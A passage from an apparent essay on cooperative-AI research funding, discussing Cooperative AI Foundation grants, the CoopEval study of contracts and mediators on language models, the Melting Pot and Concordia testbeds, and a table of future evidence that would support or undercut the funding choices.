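Game theory was the most obvious alternative, and it received money too. One of the Cooperative AI Foundation's first grants was $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on the foundations of game theory for advanced AI agents. The foundation announced that another funder would add $3 million. Its grant to Foerster's laboratory was $200,000.

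Conitzer is also a co-author of *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested contracts, mediators and other mechanisms on language models. These mechanisms should work for any rational agents, so researchers didn't have to adapt them to a new kind of network. This is some evidence that theory carries over more easily than findings about particular learners. The experiments were still necessary, because reputation helped the models much less than contracts did.

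Researchers could also have studied language models sooner, but results from GPT-3 would have become outdated at least as quickly as those from Clean Up. Better ways of writing and checking dilemmas might have stayed useful for longer.

The grants for trained agents probably didn't take much money from better projects, because the foundation couldn't find enough good proposals to spend its 2024 budget. Researchers' time was probably scarcer than money. Some of the people who built Melting Pot later built Concordia, and they might have started on it earlier if they hadn't been expanding Melting Pot.

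### Signs that would help to settle it

Future results could make the choice look better or worse.

| What to watch | Would support the choice | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models trained in groups on their own payoffs | Opponent shaping keeps them cooperative with strangers | It fails, or unrelated methods work better |
| Predictions made before an experiment | Results from trained agents predict how language models will behave in a new dilemma | Game theory or the wording of the prompt predicts it just as well |
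| New testbeds for deployed agents | Teams with no link to Melting Pot adopt its tests with unfamiliar partners | They ignore these tests or develop them independently |
| Failures among deployed agents | Free-riding and overuse of shared resources are common | Most failures are of kinds the games didn't include |

Some evidence about testbeds could be available by 2028. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners planned to choose projects in autumn 2026, and each will last one or two years. Researchers could test predictions sooner. For example, they could use the results from small networks to predict how self-interested language models will behave in Clean Up, and publish those predictions before training the models.
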